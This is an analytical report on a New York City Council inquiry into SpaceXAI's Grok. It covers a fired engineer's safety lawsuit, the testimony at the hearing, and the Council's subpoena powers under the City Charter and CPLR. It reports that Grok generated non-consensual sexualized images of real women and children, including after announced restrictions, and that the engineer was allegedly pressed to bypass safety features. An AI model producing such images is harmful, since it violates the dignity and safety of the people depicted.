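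In his most serious warning, Kim said he had built systems used to train Grok and had raised concerns that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, who relayed a report by the New York broadcaster PIX11. Kim said his boss had told him that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Kang's article is the English version of a Korean article about an American broadcast, so it is a reasonable source for what Kim said but a poor one for his exact words.

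A warning that Grok could help with a weapon is also not evidence that it did. To judge the risk, the Council would need to know what Kim's tests found, which version of Grok he tested and whether the company fixed any problems. SpaceXAI has good reason not to publish details of such tests, but it could say whether it runs them and who reviews the results.

#### The lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, three days before SpaceX was due to go public. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, described the complaint. Kim alleged that Musk expected the company to carry out proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, flouted those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He also alleged that Ba then fired him abruptly, just before Kim was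 due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

Kim's account is more favorable to Musk than the hearing might have suggested, since Kim blames a supervisor for ignoring what Musk wanted. It may also help Kim in court, because an employee who says he was trying to carry out the boss's own policy looks less like a troublemaker.

The lawsuit accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and asks for an unspecified amount of money. Kim's case probably depends on why xAI dismissed him. The timing suggests it was because of his complaints, but a company could also dismiss a manager for some other reason in the week he is giving a talk. Ba's messages from that September would be much better evidence than the timing.

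xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, and the coverage of the October hearing gives no other reason for the dismissal. So the only detailed account is Kim's. He wants damages, and he now runs an organization that exists to warn people about AI, which are both reasons to look for other evidence before accepting all of it. His testimony about the firing does not count as other evidence, because it repeated what he had already alleged in June.

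### Did Castillo Madrid know about the firing?

Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of the allegations he had raised, according to BKReader. After the hearing, Menin told reporters she believed the witness was lying, Kang reported.

Menin's suspicion was reasonable. Kim's lawsuit was four months old and named Castillo Madrid's employer, and Reuters and The Guardian had covered it. De La Rosa had told CNBC before the hearing that she wanted the company to answer questions about whistleblower protection, so anyone preparing a SpaceXAI witness should have thought of Kim first.

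Still, the reports differ on what Castillo Madrid said. According to Calibre800, Menin complained that Castillo Madrid had avoided commenting on the firing, which is different from denying any knowledge of it. According to Kang, again in translation, Castillo Madrid said she did not know about the incident. She may have meant that she had no first-hand knowledge of a personnel decision in another department, which would be true but unhelpful. If she meant that she had never heard of Kim's allegations, that is very hard to believe. It would be even harder to believe if she had heard Kim testify first, but press accounts do not give the order of the witnesses.

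The transcript would settle much of this. A perjury charge would still require proof that she knew her answer was false, and Menin's disbelief does not help prove that. The coverage of the hearing mentions no charge.

### Jess Asato

Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, also testified to the Council about Grok, but probably not on October 16. BKReader mentions her in its article on that hearing but doesn't make clear which day she testified, and Calibre800 places her at the October 5 session. No one from SpaceXAI was there to respond to her.

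Her dispute with the company began in January 2026, when X users were getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On January 6 she posted that using AI to strip women without their consent was sexual assault. About five days later, users started making Grok produce such images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). The material ranged from an image of her in a bikini to a video made from a television interview that depicted men assaulting her.

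Asato filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on June 3. The law firm Slaughter and May said it was believed to be the first claim under English law over non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and that there were signs others would follow.

The main dispute is over who made the images. xAI can say that its users did, since Grok produced them only when asked. Asato says the company is responsible because of how it built the product. "Its ability is not an accident, nor misuse," she said in a statement that Quartz (2026) published, calling it a design choice.

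Her lawyers make this argument under data protection law. A recognizable picture of a person is personal data, and the law places duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Asato argues that xAI is a controller because it designed, trained and instructed Grok. If a judge agrees, xAI would have legal duties toward her, whatever its users did. She brings a separate claim for misuse of private information.

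The MP alleges that xAI's standing instructions for Grok placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". According to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, she also says the instructions told the model to refuse help with crimes. Britain did not make it an offense to create an intimate image without consent until February 2026, after users had started making the images of her, so xAI might argue that its instructions complied with the law in January.

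The other allegation is that the video contained sexual elements that no user had requested. If she can prove this, it becomes much harder for xAI to blame its users.

In late July, Asato asked the court to order xAI to delete every copy of the images and to adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok could not make more. She also wants damages and a declaration that the company broke the law. An order protecting one person could be awkward to carry out, because xAI would have to keep some record of her face for Grok to recognize her in photographs users supplied. It might be simpler for xAI to meet her request by stopping Grok from sexualizing photographs of anyone.

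As of late July, xAI had filed no defense, the court had set no hearing date, and her allegations remained untested in court. The company did not respond to requests for comment.

### How many images, and what did the company change?

Asato's case is one of many. Researchers estimated that Grok generated three million sexualized images in a matter of days, according to *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Standard. Ground News' *Giant Musk Inflatable in Times Square Targets SpaceX, Grok* gave a figure of about 23,000 sexualized images of children between December 2025 and January 2026, which came from a congressional letter and was cited by protesters in June. Both figures are estimates, and SpaceXAI is in the best position to produce an actual count, but the failure would be serious even if they were several times too high.

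One of the earliest lawsuits came from New York. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported that St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on January 15. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked. She also says xAI failed to remove the images after she asked publicly and privately for them to be taken down.

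Governments also acted. The table lists the main cases and inquiries, with the latest stage of each that these outlets reported between January and July 2026. Some have probably progressed since then.

| Place | Action over Grok's images | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | St. Clair sued xAI | Filed January 15 | Bloomberg Law |
| California | The state attorney general opened an investigation | Under way in June | Ground News |
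| Baltimore | The city sued xAI | Filed in March | JURIST |
| Netherlands | An Amsterdam court imposed a ban | Issued in March | JURIST |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X | Under way in July | JURIST |
| United Kingdom | Asato sued xAI | No defense or hearing date by late July | The Next Web |
| France | Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into sexual imagery of children | Under way in July | The Next Web |

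Only the Amsterdam case had produced a court ruling against the company. The rest were accusations or investigations, but having so many from unconnected people and agencies makes it less likely that the whole problem is exaggerated. Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, and European Union lawmakers agreed in March to ban nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, The Next Web reported.

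According to Asato, xAI moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription around January 9, which reduced the number of people who could use it but also meant the company was now charging for it. JURIST dates further restrictions to mid-January. They probably included X no longer allowing Grok to create child sexual abuse material on the platform, a change that House Science Committee Democrats described in a statement about their letter to Musk.

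The Democrats saw no indication that this block covered the separate Grok app. It is unclear from accounts of the hearing whether Menin tested Grok on X or in the app. If she used X, a restriction the company had already announced may have failed, depending on how far it covered adults. If she used the app, the company may never have applied the restriction there. Castillo Madrid could have been asked whether Menin's result came from a technical fault or a choice by the company.

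Whatever its cause, Menin's result is consistent with earlier evidence. JURIST reported that Grok still produced such images after the mid-January restrictions, and in October, nine months after the scandal, Menin apparently needed only a few seconds to produce them. According to Ground News, SpaceX warned investors before its stock sale that Grok's mode for sexual and other adult content could bring "heightened risks". The warning shows that SpaceX knew about the problem well before the Council asked, though it isn't an admission of fault, because companies list risks broadly in such disclosures.

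### Could a government affairs manager have answered the questions?

According to Calibre800, Menin called SpaceXAI's explanations completely unsatisfactory and not credible. De La Rosa said that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of rogue AI, and concluded that they could not regulate themselves. She was talking about AI companies in general, so her criticism was partly of the four that had testified on October 5. The coverage includes no reply from SpaceXAI to either of them. The company's reported defense was that it has strict controls and focuses on safety, and it offered to look into Menin's image.

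Castillo Madrid's offer was a fair answer to part of the question, because to find out why Grok made a particular image, someone has to look up the request and see which safeguard failed. But calling the image a "specific instance" treats it as a one-off, when people had been complaining about similar images since January.

SpaceXAI's government affairs manager could have answered other questions with preparation, and the company had about a month to prepare her. She should have known whether it allows sexualized images of real people, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic had been asking about it all year. She could have asked a colleague for the current number of safety staff and for the whistleblower policy, if the company has one.

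Sending someone from the policy side was also normal, as most of the companies had done so on October 5. It worked less well for SpaceXAI because its hearing was about a known fault in one product. An engineer testifying beside Castillo Madrid could have described the safeguards and what had changed since January, but would also have been under oath while several lawsuits were pending.

Castillo Madrid needed no technical knowledge to answer the question about Kim, and could have said that the company does not discuss ongoing lawsuits. That answer would have frustrated Menin, but she could hardly have called it a lie.

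## Where does the Council get its power to subpoena a private company?

The Council's power to subpoena comes from Section 29 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, which lets Council committees investigate city matters and make people testify under oath. It has no exception for private companies. If SpaceXAI had fought the subpoena, a judge would probably have accepted that AI safety was a proper subject for the Council to investigate and that the Council wanted the testimony to help it write laws. The company had a better argument about procedure, because Menin seems to have ordered the subpoena without a vote, for a hearing before the Committee of the Whole, and Section 29 does not list that committee among the bodies that can compel testimony.

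### What Section 29 allows

Section 21 of the New York City Charter makes the Council "the legislative body of the city". Section 29 deals separately with investigating a subject and with compelling people to testify about it.

Subdivision (a) lets the Council investigate as a Committee of the Whole, through any standing (permanent) committee, such as the Committee on Technology, or through any special committee it creates for a particular job. Investigations can proceed "through hearings or otherwise", which leaves room for letters and staff interviews.

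The subject must be within the Council's jurisdiction and fall into one of several fairly broad categories. It can relate to the "property, affairs, or government" of the city or of any county within it (each borough is also a county), to any of the Council's other powers, or to the carrying out of the Charter or any law relating to the city.

The phrase about other powers probably helps the Council most against a private company. Those powers include passing local laws, so the Council can argue that it may investigate anything it could pass a law about, even if no city agency or city money is involved.

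Subdivision (b) lets any "standing or special committee" require "such persons as it may deem necessary" to attend and testify under oath, and demand "books, accounts, papers and other evidence relative to the inquiry". New York law usually counts a corporation as a person, so "persons" very likely includes SpaceXAI.

The Committee of the Whole appears in subdivision (a) but not in subdivision (b). The drafters may have assumed that the full Council could do whatever its committees could. But the Council ordered SpaceXAI to appear before the Committee of the Whole, so the company's lawyers had reason to notice the omission.

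The state's General City Law gives cities a similar power in broader words, letting them investigate "all matters of concern to the city or its inhabitants" and subpoena witnesses. This wording helps the Council justify its choice of subject, because many things concern New Yorkers without being city business in a narrow sense. The law is less useful on procedure, because it gives the power to the city and leaves other laws to determine which officials use it.

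### Who can sign a subpoena?

Under Rule 7.150 in the New York City Council's *Rules of the Council* (2023), the chair of a standing committee can sign a subpoena after a majority of the committee votes for it. The Speaker can also sign one for a standing committee, apparently without a vote. The wording is "upon majority vote of said committee, or the Speaker, may sign a subpoena", which most naturally means that only the chair needs the vote. A separate sentence lets the Speaker sign for "a select committee or legislative panel".

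The law firm Covington described the rule differently in January 2026 advice to clients about the new Council. It said a committee chair can sign a subpoena after a majority vote, and the Speaker can sign one for a select committee or legislative panel. It did not mention the Speaker's power to sign for a standing committee. If that power no longer existed, Menin would have needed a majority vote of the Committee on Technology before the Council could subpoena anyone to appear before that committee.

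The words missing from Covington's version of Rule 7.150 were probably still in the rule. The Council continued its existing rules by voice vote on January 3, 2024, according to the New York City Council's *Rules of the Council* (2024). It later passed a package of amendments by 41 votes to 8, over the objection of a member who wanted the next Council to write its own rules, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes government meetings. On January 7, 2026, Council Member Sandra Ung moved to continue the 2024–2025 rules, according to citymeetings.nyc (2026). The amendments could have changed Rule 7.150, but Covington told its clients that the subpoena provisions "have remained unchanged in recent years", so the firm most likely left out a few important words when it shortened the rule.

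### How have judges read the power?

The most useful New York City cases come from the first years of the Charter that took effect in 1938, when Council committees repeatedly demanded information from Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia's administration. Those cases concern Section 43, a forerunner of Section 29. Section 43 was narrower in some respects, since only special committees could use it, and only on matters concerning the city's property, affairs or government.

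#### Can a court review a Council subpoena?

In 1938 the Council appointed a committee to examine the city's welfare department. The mayor later told his commissioner of investigation, William Herlands, to examine much the same thing. In May 1939 the committee subpoenaed Herlands for his files and also subpoenaed one of his examiners. Herlands asked a judge to cancel both subpoenas because he thought early disclosure would ruin his own investigation. The committee replied that the courts had no authority to interfere with a legislature.

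Rosenman (1939), in *Herlands v. Surpless*, rejected the committee's argument that courts could not review a city council's subpoenas, but still ruled in its favor. If that argument were right, he reasoned, courts could not review the subpoenas of even the smallest village. A council also needs a court to enforce its subpoena against a witness who refuses, and a court that can enforce a subpoena must be able to cancel an invalid one.

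On the merits, however, Rosenman found nothing in the statutes that limited whom the Council could call, as long as the evidence was relevant. Herlands' fears might be justified, he wrote, but it was not the court's job to tell the Council how to use its power. The higher courts affirmed the decision.

To get its subpoena canceled before October 5, SpaceXAI would therefore have had to show that the Council lacked authority or that the testimony was irrelevant. Arguing that the hearing was badly timed or embarrassing would probably have failed, as Herlands' more sympathetic argument did.

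#### How far does the power reach?

The leading case is *Matter of LaGuardia v. Smith*, which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided in 1942. A Council committee was investigating the Municipal Civil Service Commission, including how people got jobs at a city information center. A city employee had already looked into the center's staff for the mayor and written a report. The committee subpoenaed the mayor's secretary for the report. When the city's lawyer said the mayor had the papers, the committee subpoenaed the mayor.

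LaGuardia did not dispute the report's relevance, but he argued that the Council could not demand his records because the mayor and the Council were independent of each other, like the president and Congress. Judge Lewis rejected this argument, writing that the separation of powers applies to the national and state governments, but a city is created by the state and has only the structure the state gives it. The Charter did not exempt the mayor, and the court declined to create an exemption.

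SpaceXAI could not have made LaGuardia's argument, because it is not a branch of city government, but Lewis's reading of the Charter is still relevant. He called the power of investigation "broad", treated it as "an essential auxiliary" to lawmaking, and wrote that the court had to assume the committee had a legitimate objective. A company seeking an unwritten exception to Section 29 would have to explain why it deserved one when the mayor did not. It could argue that a private company has more right to be left alone than a public official answering for public business.

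#### Private targets

Balog, a witness in Yonkers, made roughly that reply in 1947, when a committee of the city's Common Council subpoenaed several people, including him, for an inquiry into municipal affairs. He did not work for the city, and he argued that the subpoena power covered only city employees and that the committee had no right to disturb his privacy.

In *Frank v. Balog*, Bailey (1947) ordered the witness to testify. He considered municipal affairs to include conditions that affected "the entire population of the City, not alone employees". He wrote that a legislature that can pass laws can seek information on "any matter which may become the subject of a law". If it can ask about any matter, he reasoned, it can ask any witness, subject to other legal limits. An appeals court affirmed the ruling. The case arose in Yonkers, whose charter was worded in less detail than New York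 City's, which makes the ruling more helpful to Menin.

Businesses have lost similar challenges to subpoenas from other New York City officials. The company that ran the 1964–65 World's Fair challenged a subpoena from the city comptroller, Abraham Beame, who was investigating its contract with the city. The company had used city property for the fair, had to restore that property, and owed the city the net revenue. The courts upheld the subpoena because the company's dealings were of genuine concern to the city.

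That case is a fairly weak precedent for the SpaceXAI subpoena. The World's Fair company had a contract with the city and owed it money, and nobody has reported that SpaceXAI does.

An older case about milk is closer. In the 1940s the city's commissioner of investigation, while studying milk prices, subpoenaed the Dairymen's League, a farmers' cooperative, for records of customers who had paid less than the list price. An appeals court upheld the subpoena in 1948, partly because the city bought a lot of milk for its own institutions and partly because the sale of milk mattered greatly to the health and well-being of the city's people. The second reason does not depend on any contract, and a lawyer for the Council could make a similar argument about a chatbot that New Yorkers use. A lawyer for SpaceXAI would answer that nobody needs Grok, whereas most households needed milk in 1948.

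In both business cases, though, an official whose job was to audit or investigate issued the subpoena, not the Council. The cases are good evidence that a city inquiry can extend to a private business, but they do not establish what procedure the Council must follow.

#### One council member acting alone

Anthony Massar chaired the Municipal and Public Affairs Committee of the Common Council in Binghamton, a small city in upstate New York. After local television reported that the area had more sex offenders per capita than any other metropolitan area in the state, Massar announced an investigation and subpoenaed local charities for documents about housing and treating offenders. The city's lawyer had told him beforehand that he had no authority to do this, and neither the Common Council nor his committee had approved the subpoenas.

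One charity complied and three refused. Massar served a second round of subpoenas, got the same answer and went to court.

Lebous (2007), in *Matter of Massar (Family & Children's Socy. of Broome County)*, refused to enforce the subpoenas. He accepted that the subject was of great public concern but said this was irrelevant. He held that judges must read laws granting subpoena power strictly, and that the laws that applied to Binghamton gave the power to the Common Council or the city, not to a committee or its chair. Massar therefore could not use it on his own.

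Lebous also pointed out that one of those laws covered only city officers and departments, not private organizations. That law applies to cities of Binghamton's class, so it would not have protected SpaceXAI. His decision came from a trial court, so a judge in Manhattan could decline to follow it.

The ruling can be reconciled with the broad reading that Lewis gave the Charter in 1942, because the two judges were deciding different questions. LaGuardia lost on how far the Council's power reached, while Massar lost on who held it. A judge could read Section 29 broadly on the subjects and witnesses it covers and still insist that the right people use the power in the right way.

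### Was this the first Council subpoena to a private party?

Covington wrote to its clients in January 2026 that Menin intended to subpoena private parties "for the first time". It cited no search of the Council's history, and the claim may have come from Menin's own complaint that the Council had neglected this power.

The older cases are consistent with it. Besides Herlands and the mayor, Council committees subpoenaed the president of the civil service commission and the director of WNYC, then the city's radio station, as O'Brien recounted in *In re Radio Station WNYC*. All of them were public officials. The subpoenas to private targets in the cases above did not come from the Council.

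| Year of the dispute | Who issued the subpoena | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | New York City Council committee | Director of the city's radio station |
| 1939 | New York City Council committee | Commissioner of investigation and an examiner |
| 1940 | New York City Council committee | President of the civil service commission |
| 1942 | New York City Council committee | Mayor LaGuardia |
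| 1947 | Yonkers Common Council committee | Balog, who did not work for the city |
| 1948 | New York City's commissioner of investigation | Dairymen's League |
| 1965 | New York City's comptroller | World's Fair company |
| 2007 | One Binghamton council member | Four charities |

But court cases are a poor way to count subpoenas, because a witness who obeys one usually leaves no court record. The claim has some support from recent memory. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) quoted Council Member Gale Brewer, a former chair of the Committee on Oversight and Investigations, calling the power rarely used. She also did not recall the Council considering using it in the past.

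So the claim is probably true of the past few decades and unproven before that. The September 28 order may have been the first to a private company, but Menin's Council also subpoenaed two private individuals, the former researchers Kokotajlo and Turner, for the October 5 hearing. The Council might have subpoenaed another company first. In August it had opened an investigation into four prediction markets, including Kalshi and Polymarket, and City & State suggested a subpoena might follow if they refused to cooperate.

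If this subpoena was the first of its kind, that would not have given SpaceXAI much of a defense, because a power does not lapse from disuse. But it would mean that no judge had ruled on how Section 29 applies to a company like SpaceXAI, so each side would have had to argue from cases about other subjects, such as mayors and milk, instead.

### Is AI safety a city matter?

The Council's best argument is that its members were already considering AI bills, including Menin's on which systems a business could sell or deploy in the city. If a council can investigate anything it might legislate on, as Bailey held, this one could plainly investigate SpaceXAI's product. The Council's rules also give the Committee on Technology a broad subject, "Technology in New York City".

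SpaceXAI could have answered that an AI system escaping human control is not a New York City matter in any useful sense, because it would affect everyone and the people who could prevent it work in California and Tennessee. If anything that might hurt New Yorkers is a city matter, then the words "within its jurisdiction" in Section 29 don't limit what the Council can investigate, and a Council committee could subpoena a Swiss bank about the global economy.

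The company could also have argued that the Council has no power to investigate what it has no power to regulate. State or federal law can override city law on a subject, which is called preemption, and a city bill that a court would strike down is a weak basis for a subpoena.

The nearest precedent on this point is from 1940, when the president of New York's civil service commission refused to take an oath before a Council subcommittee, partly because the state had already set up a complete civil service system. McLaughlin (1940), in *In re Smith*, partly agreed. He wrote that an investigation that interfered with the state's merit system for hiring would be outside the Council's functions. But the Council could legislate on the health, safety and welfare of civil servants, among other things, and this was enough to make the subpoena valid.

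If a judge had followed McLaughlin, the Council would only have had to identify some part of the subject that it could legislate on. Fake sexual images of New Yorkers and the privacy of Grok users in the city would both be good candidates. The judge would not have needed to decide whether a city can regulate the most advanced AI. SpaceXAI could then have objected to particular questions about human extinction, but it would still have had to send a witness.

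SpaceXAI's location raises a separate difficulty because its offices are in Texas and California. A New York court held in 1969 that a city commission could serve a subpoena anywhere in the state, but another held in 1976 that a local agency could not serve one outside its own area. Neither ruling allows service outside the state. The Council might have gotten around this by serving someone in New York authorized to accept the papers for the company. The Council would probably have won a dispute over the subpoena's subject matter.

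### Did the Council want the testimony for lawmaking?

This was the Council's strongest ground, because it had already published its bills and its letter to SpaceXAI tied the investigation to possible legislation. Judges have also been reluctant to question a council's stated purpose. Bailey refused to "indulge in conjecture" about the motives of the Yonkers council.

SpaceXAI would have relied on Menin's own words in its reply. Covington reported that she campaigned for Speaker partly on using subpoenas for "holding bad corporate actors accountable", which sounds more like a prosecutor's purpose than a legislator's. The company could have argued that the Council had already written its bills and wanted to summon a famous defendant rather than gather information. But Menin wrote to four of its competitors the same week, which makes it hard to argue that she singled out Musk.

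Even a good argument about Menin's motives might have failed, because under the Charter an investigation might not need to aim at a new law. In the 1940 case, the Council's resolution did not mention legislation, and the Council meant to ask the mayor to remove the people responsible if the charges proved true. McLaughlin thought the omission might have been a problem for a legislature with no express power to investigate. But he held that the wording of the resolution did not matter, because the Charter gave the Council that power for any matter relating to the city's affairs.

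Section 29 also lets the Council investigate how laws relating to the city work in practice. This would include Grok's images if members suspected that they broke a law that already applied in the city. A judge would expect the questions to stay relevant. Although some of those about Devin Kim's firing might look like part of an employment dispute, the Council had reason to ask them because it was considering protections for whistleblowers, and Kim says he was fired for raising safety concerns.

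### Did the right person sign after the right vote?

Menin and the Council's general counsel issued the subpoena, and Stan's report that Menin authorized it does not mention a committee vote. A vote could have happened without the press noticing, but it would have been hard to arrange in time. The subpoena came only a weekend after the Council's deadline for the companies, and under the 2023 rules, committees vote in person and in open session, with at least 72 hours' public notice where practical.

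If nobody voted on the subpoena, SpaceXAI had a respectable case against it. Section 29 gives committees, not the Speaker, the power to compel testimony. New York's General Construction Law generally requires a majority of a public body to exercise the body's powers, unless another law indicates otherwise. Massar lost because he used a power that belonged to a larger group, and the company could have argued that Menin did the same, though she held a higher position.

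The Council had a good answer, which is that Menin acted under her Council's rules, whereas Massar acted against his council's wishes. All the members vote on those rules, and Rule 7.150 lets the Speaker sign, so the Council had in effect given its approval in advance. The 1940 case supports this approach. There the Council had authorized each member of a special committee to question witnesses alone, and McLaughlin upheld the arrangement. He reasoned that since the Council could have appointed a committee of one, it could also appoint a subcommittee of one.

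SpaceXAI could still have argued that its case was different from that one. The 1940 resolution covered one investigation that the whole Council had voted to hold, whereas Rule 7.150 lets a Speaker decide alone, on any subject, for years. The 1940 subcommittees also could not punish anyone for contempt.

The Committee of the Whole is a harder problem for the Council because subdivision (b) does not mention it. Subdivision (a) lists it separately from standing and special committees, so the drafters apparently considered it different from both. A judge who read subpoena powers as strictly as Lebous did might conclude that the full Council can investigate AI but cannot force anyone to attend.

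Rule 7.150 has a similar gap: it does not mention the Committee of the Whole, which the Speaker chairs under the 2023 rules. It is debatable whether all 51 members sitting together are a "legislative panel". If they are not, the Speaker's clearest power is to sign subpoenas for a standing committee, but SpaceXAI was due before the whole Council on October 5.

The Council's best response would have been that this result is silly. Every member of the Committee on Technology also sits on the Committee of the Whole, so it would be odd if five members could compel a witness but all 51 could not. Rosenman had also written that the Charter's investigation clause merely confirmed a power that legislatures already have because they make laws. If so, the Council did not need subdivision (b) to mention the Committee of the Whole. And since De La Rosa led the October 5 hearing with Menin, the Council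 might have shown that the Committee on Technology was formally taking part. The wording of the subpoena and the official hearing notice would be the best evidence of that.

A judge would probably have sided with the Council here too, but with less confidence than on the other two points. City & State had warned in August, writing about the mayor's administration, that losing a subpoena fight in court could weaken later attempts. The warning also applies here, because a ruling that the Speaker needs a committee's vote would bind Menin in every future investigation.

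It would not have protected SpaceXAI for long, because the Committee on Technology could have met, voted and sent the company a new subpoena to appear before it, signed by De La Rosa. Under the 2023 rules a standing committee can have as few as five members, and three votes would have been enough in a committee that size.

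## What could a court have done if SpaceXAI had kept refusing?

If the Council had gone to court and won, a judge would have ordered SpaceXAI to testify. At that stage the company would have owed at most $100, plus any loss the Council could prove. It would have risked larger fines only if it then defied the judge. Its location was probably its best defense. A New York judge can give orders to an out-of-state company that does enough business in the state, but has very little power over an executive who stays in Texas, as Musk could have done.

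### How a judge enforces a Council subpoena

Under Section 2308 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), the state law on how civil cases work, a body such as the Council "may move in the supreme court to compel compliance" if someone ignores its subpoena (New York State Senate, *Disobedience of subpoena*).

Covington wrote in its January advice to clients that this procedure "presumably" covers Council subpoenas. The law firm could have been more confident, because Rosenman wrote in 1939 that Council committees needed a court to enforce their subpoenas, unlike the state legislature, which could enforce its own. Massar also brought his unsuccessful case in Binghamton under Section 2308.

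A judge would first have decided whether the Council had the authority to issue the subpoena. SpaceXAI could have argued that Menin needed a committee's vote. If the judge had disagreed, an order to comply would have been fairly automatic, because under the statute a judge who finds that a subpoena was authorized "shall order compliance". The other measures are mostly optional.

| What the company or its witness does | What the judge can do | Limit |
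|---|---|---|
| Misses the hearing | Order the company to testify and charge it costs | $50 in costs |
| Misses the hearing | Make it pay the Council a penalty | $50 |
| Misses the hearing | Make it pay the Council damages | The loss that the absence caused |
| Misses the hearing | Send a sheriff to bring in a witness | The witness must be in New York |
| Attends but refuses to answer a proper question | Jail the witness until he or she answers | A court reviews the case at least every 90 days |
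| Defies the judge's order | Punish the company or person for contempt | Only a person can go to jail |

The costs and the penalty together come to less than the price of one SpaceX share, which the company expected to sell for $135 in June. To get damages, the Council would have had to show what SpaceXAI's absence cost it. The most obvious expense was a second hearing, but the Council already pays most of the people who run its hearings.

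Covington's summary of these rules wrongly says that the court is "directed to impose a $50 penalty" and to compel compliance by imposing damages. The statute directs the judge to order compliance. The judge can charge at most $50 for either costs or the penalty, as a judge also explained in *Calderon v Holland* (on Justia), and damages compensate the Council for a loss. A client who relied on the summary might think that a company can pay instead of testifying, but the judge's order to testify would still stand after the company had paid.

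Covington also left out the risk of jail for a witness who attends but won't answer, and mentioned imprisonment only for people who defy a court order. Under Section 2308, the Council could instead give the judge a sworn statement that a witness had refused, without reasonable cause, to answer a "legal and pertinent question". The judge could then jail the witness, and the warrant would have to include the question.

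Castillo Madrid, SpaceXAI's witness on October 16, was probably never close to being arrested. She testified that she was unaware of Kim's firing, which is an answer, even if Menin thought it was a lie. She also appeared by video, and if she was outside New York, its sheriffs could not have arrested her.

Contempt is the serious threat to a company. In 2022 a Manhattan judge ordered Donald Trump to comply with the state attorney general's subpoena for documents, then fined him $10,000 a day for failing to do so. The fines totaled $110,000. SpaceX could easily have paid that much, but a judge can raise a daily fine that isn't working. Defying a court would also have been embarrassing for a newly public company to explain to its shareholders.

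#### How long would it have taken?

A recent case gives a rough idea. Letitia James, the state attorney general, was investigating Michael Agusta over possible violations of employment law involving people who worked on his house and property, and her office subpoenaed him to testify in Manhattan. He offered to testify only in Nassau County, just outside the city, and missed his appointment on January 20, 2026. James's office went to court in February. In *People v Agusta*, Lebovits (2026) ordered him on May 5 to testify in Manhattan within 14 days.

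At that pace, a petition in mid-October would have brought SpaceXAI before the Council in about January 2027. A judge might have moved faster for a case with so much publicity, but an appeal could have slowed it down. In 1939, Rosenman ruled for the Council but said his order could include a pause to give the losing side time to ask an appeals court for a longer one.

James's office also asked for $5,873.70 in legal fees and costs because Agusta had made it go to court. Lebovits denied the request, quoting an earlier appeals court ruling that someone who receives a non-judicial subpoena may "safely wait" until the other side asks a judge to enforce it.

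SpaceXAI took little legal risk by staying away on October 5, because New York courts are lenient about this kind of disobedience until a judge gets involved. Menin's plan to "pursue this matter in court", which CNBC reported, was a much greater threat than the subpoena alone.

The Council would have risked little money by going to court. When Massar lost in Binghamton, Lebous awarded the charities the costs of the motion but not their lawyers' fees.

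### Which objections could SpaceXAI have raised?

SpaceXAI could have challenged the subpoena, first by asking the Council to withdraw or change it. If the Council refused, the company could have filed a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel a subpoena. Section 2304 of the CPLR, published as the New York State Senate's *Motion to quash, fix conditions or modify* (2014), sets out this order for subpoenas from bodies other than courts. A judge can also change a subpoena or attach reasonable conditions to it.

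The company's lawyers would have had reason to write to the Council before moving to quash the subpoena, even if they expected a refusal. In a Brooklyn case that the New York courts (2024) published, one side argued that the other's motion to quash was premature because it had skipped this step.

The law requires a motion to quash to be made "promptly", and a ruling posted on Trellis, a website that collects court records, repeats the usual advice to file it before the witness is due. That gave SpaceXAI seven days to file. Missing that date might not have mattered much, since Agusta asked for changes to his subpoena only after James's office had gone to court, and Lebovits considered the request anyway.

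SpaceXAI could have asked for a later date, a video link, a narrower list of topics or a closed session for sensitive questions. It may have done some of this in its reply to the subpoena, and it did testify by video at a later date. These are ordinary requests, and a judge might have questioned why the two sides needed a court to settle them.

#### Irrelevance

SpaceXAI would have had to meet a demanding test to get the whole subpoena canceled. According to Lebovits, a witness can meet it by showing either that it is "inevitable or obvious" that the inquiry will uncover nothing legitimate, or that the information is "utterly irrelevant" to any proper inquiry. It is hard to see how SpaceXAI could have shown either, since it makes Grok and the Council was considering bills on AI safety.

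The Council would also have had to explain its subpoena. New York's highest court ruled in 2014, in *Matter of Kapon v. Koch*, that the side issuing a subpoena must first state the circumstances or reasons behind it. Only then must the other side prove that the material sought is irrelevant, as a judge explained in another ruling available on Trellis. *Kapon* concerned a lawsuit, not a legislature's investigation, but the Council's letter about risks to safety, privacy and the economy would probably have satisfied the same rule.

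An older case, *In re Barone*, would have helped the company more. The Waterfront Commission, which licensed businesses and workers in New York Harbor, had subpoenaed the records of a union whose members did not have to register with it. The judge agreed that a power to investigate should be broader than a power to regulate. But he wanted "a clear showing" of relevance when an agency investigates people it does not regulate, and he found the relevance of most of the records unclear.

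The Council does not regulate SpaceXAI either, so a judge who followed *Barone* would have asked for more than a general claim that AI is dangerous. The Council could have pointed to its bills and to the sexualized images of real people. *Barone* also involved a union fighting a demand for lists of records, whereas SpaceXAI faced an order to send one witness. A judge might reasonably let a witness attend and then deal with irrelevant questions one at a time.

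#### Burden and harassment

A company can object that complying with a subpoena would take too much time or money. This objection works best against demands for years of emails. SpaceXAI had to prepare only one person for one hearing, and it had known for two weeks that the Council wanted to hear from it. Agusta lost on this point because he gave no medical or other reason why a trip to Manhattan would be too hard on him.

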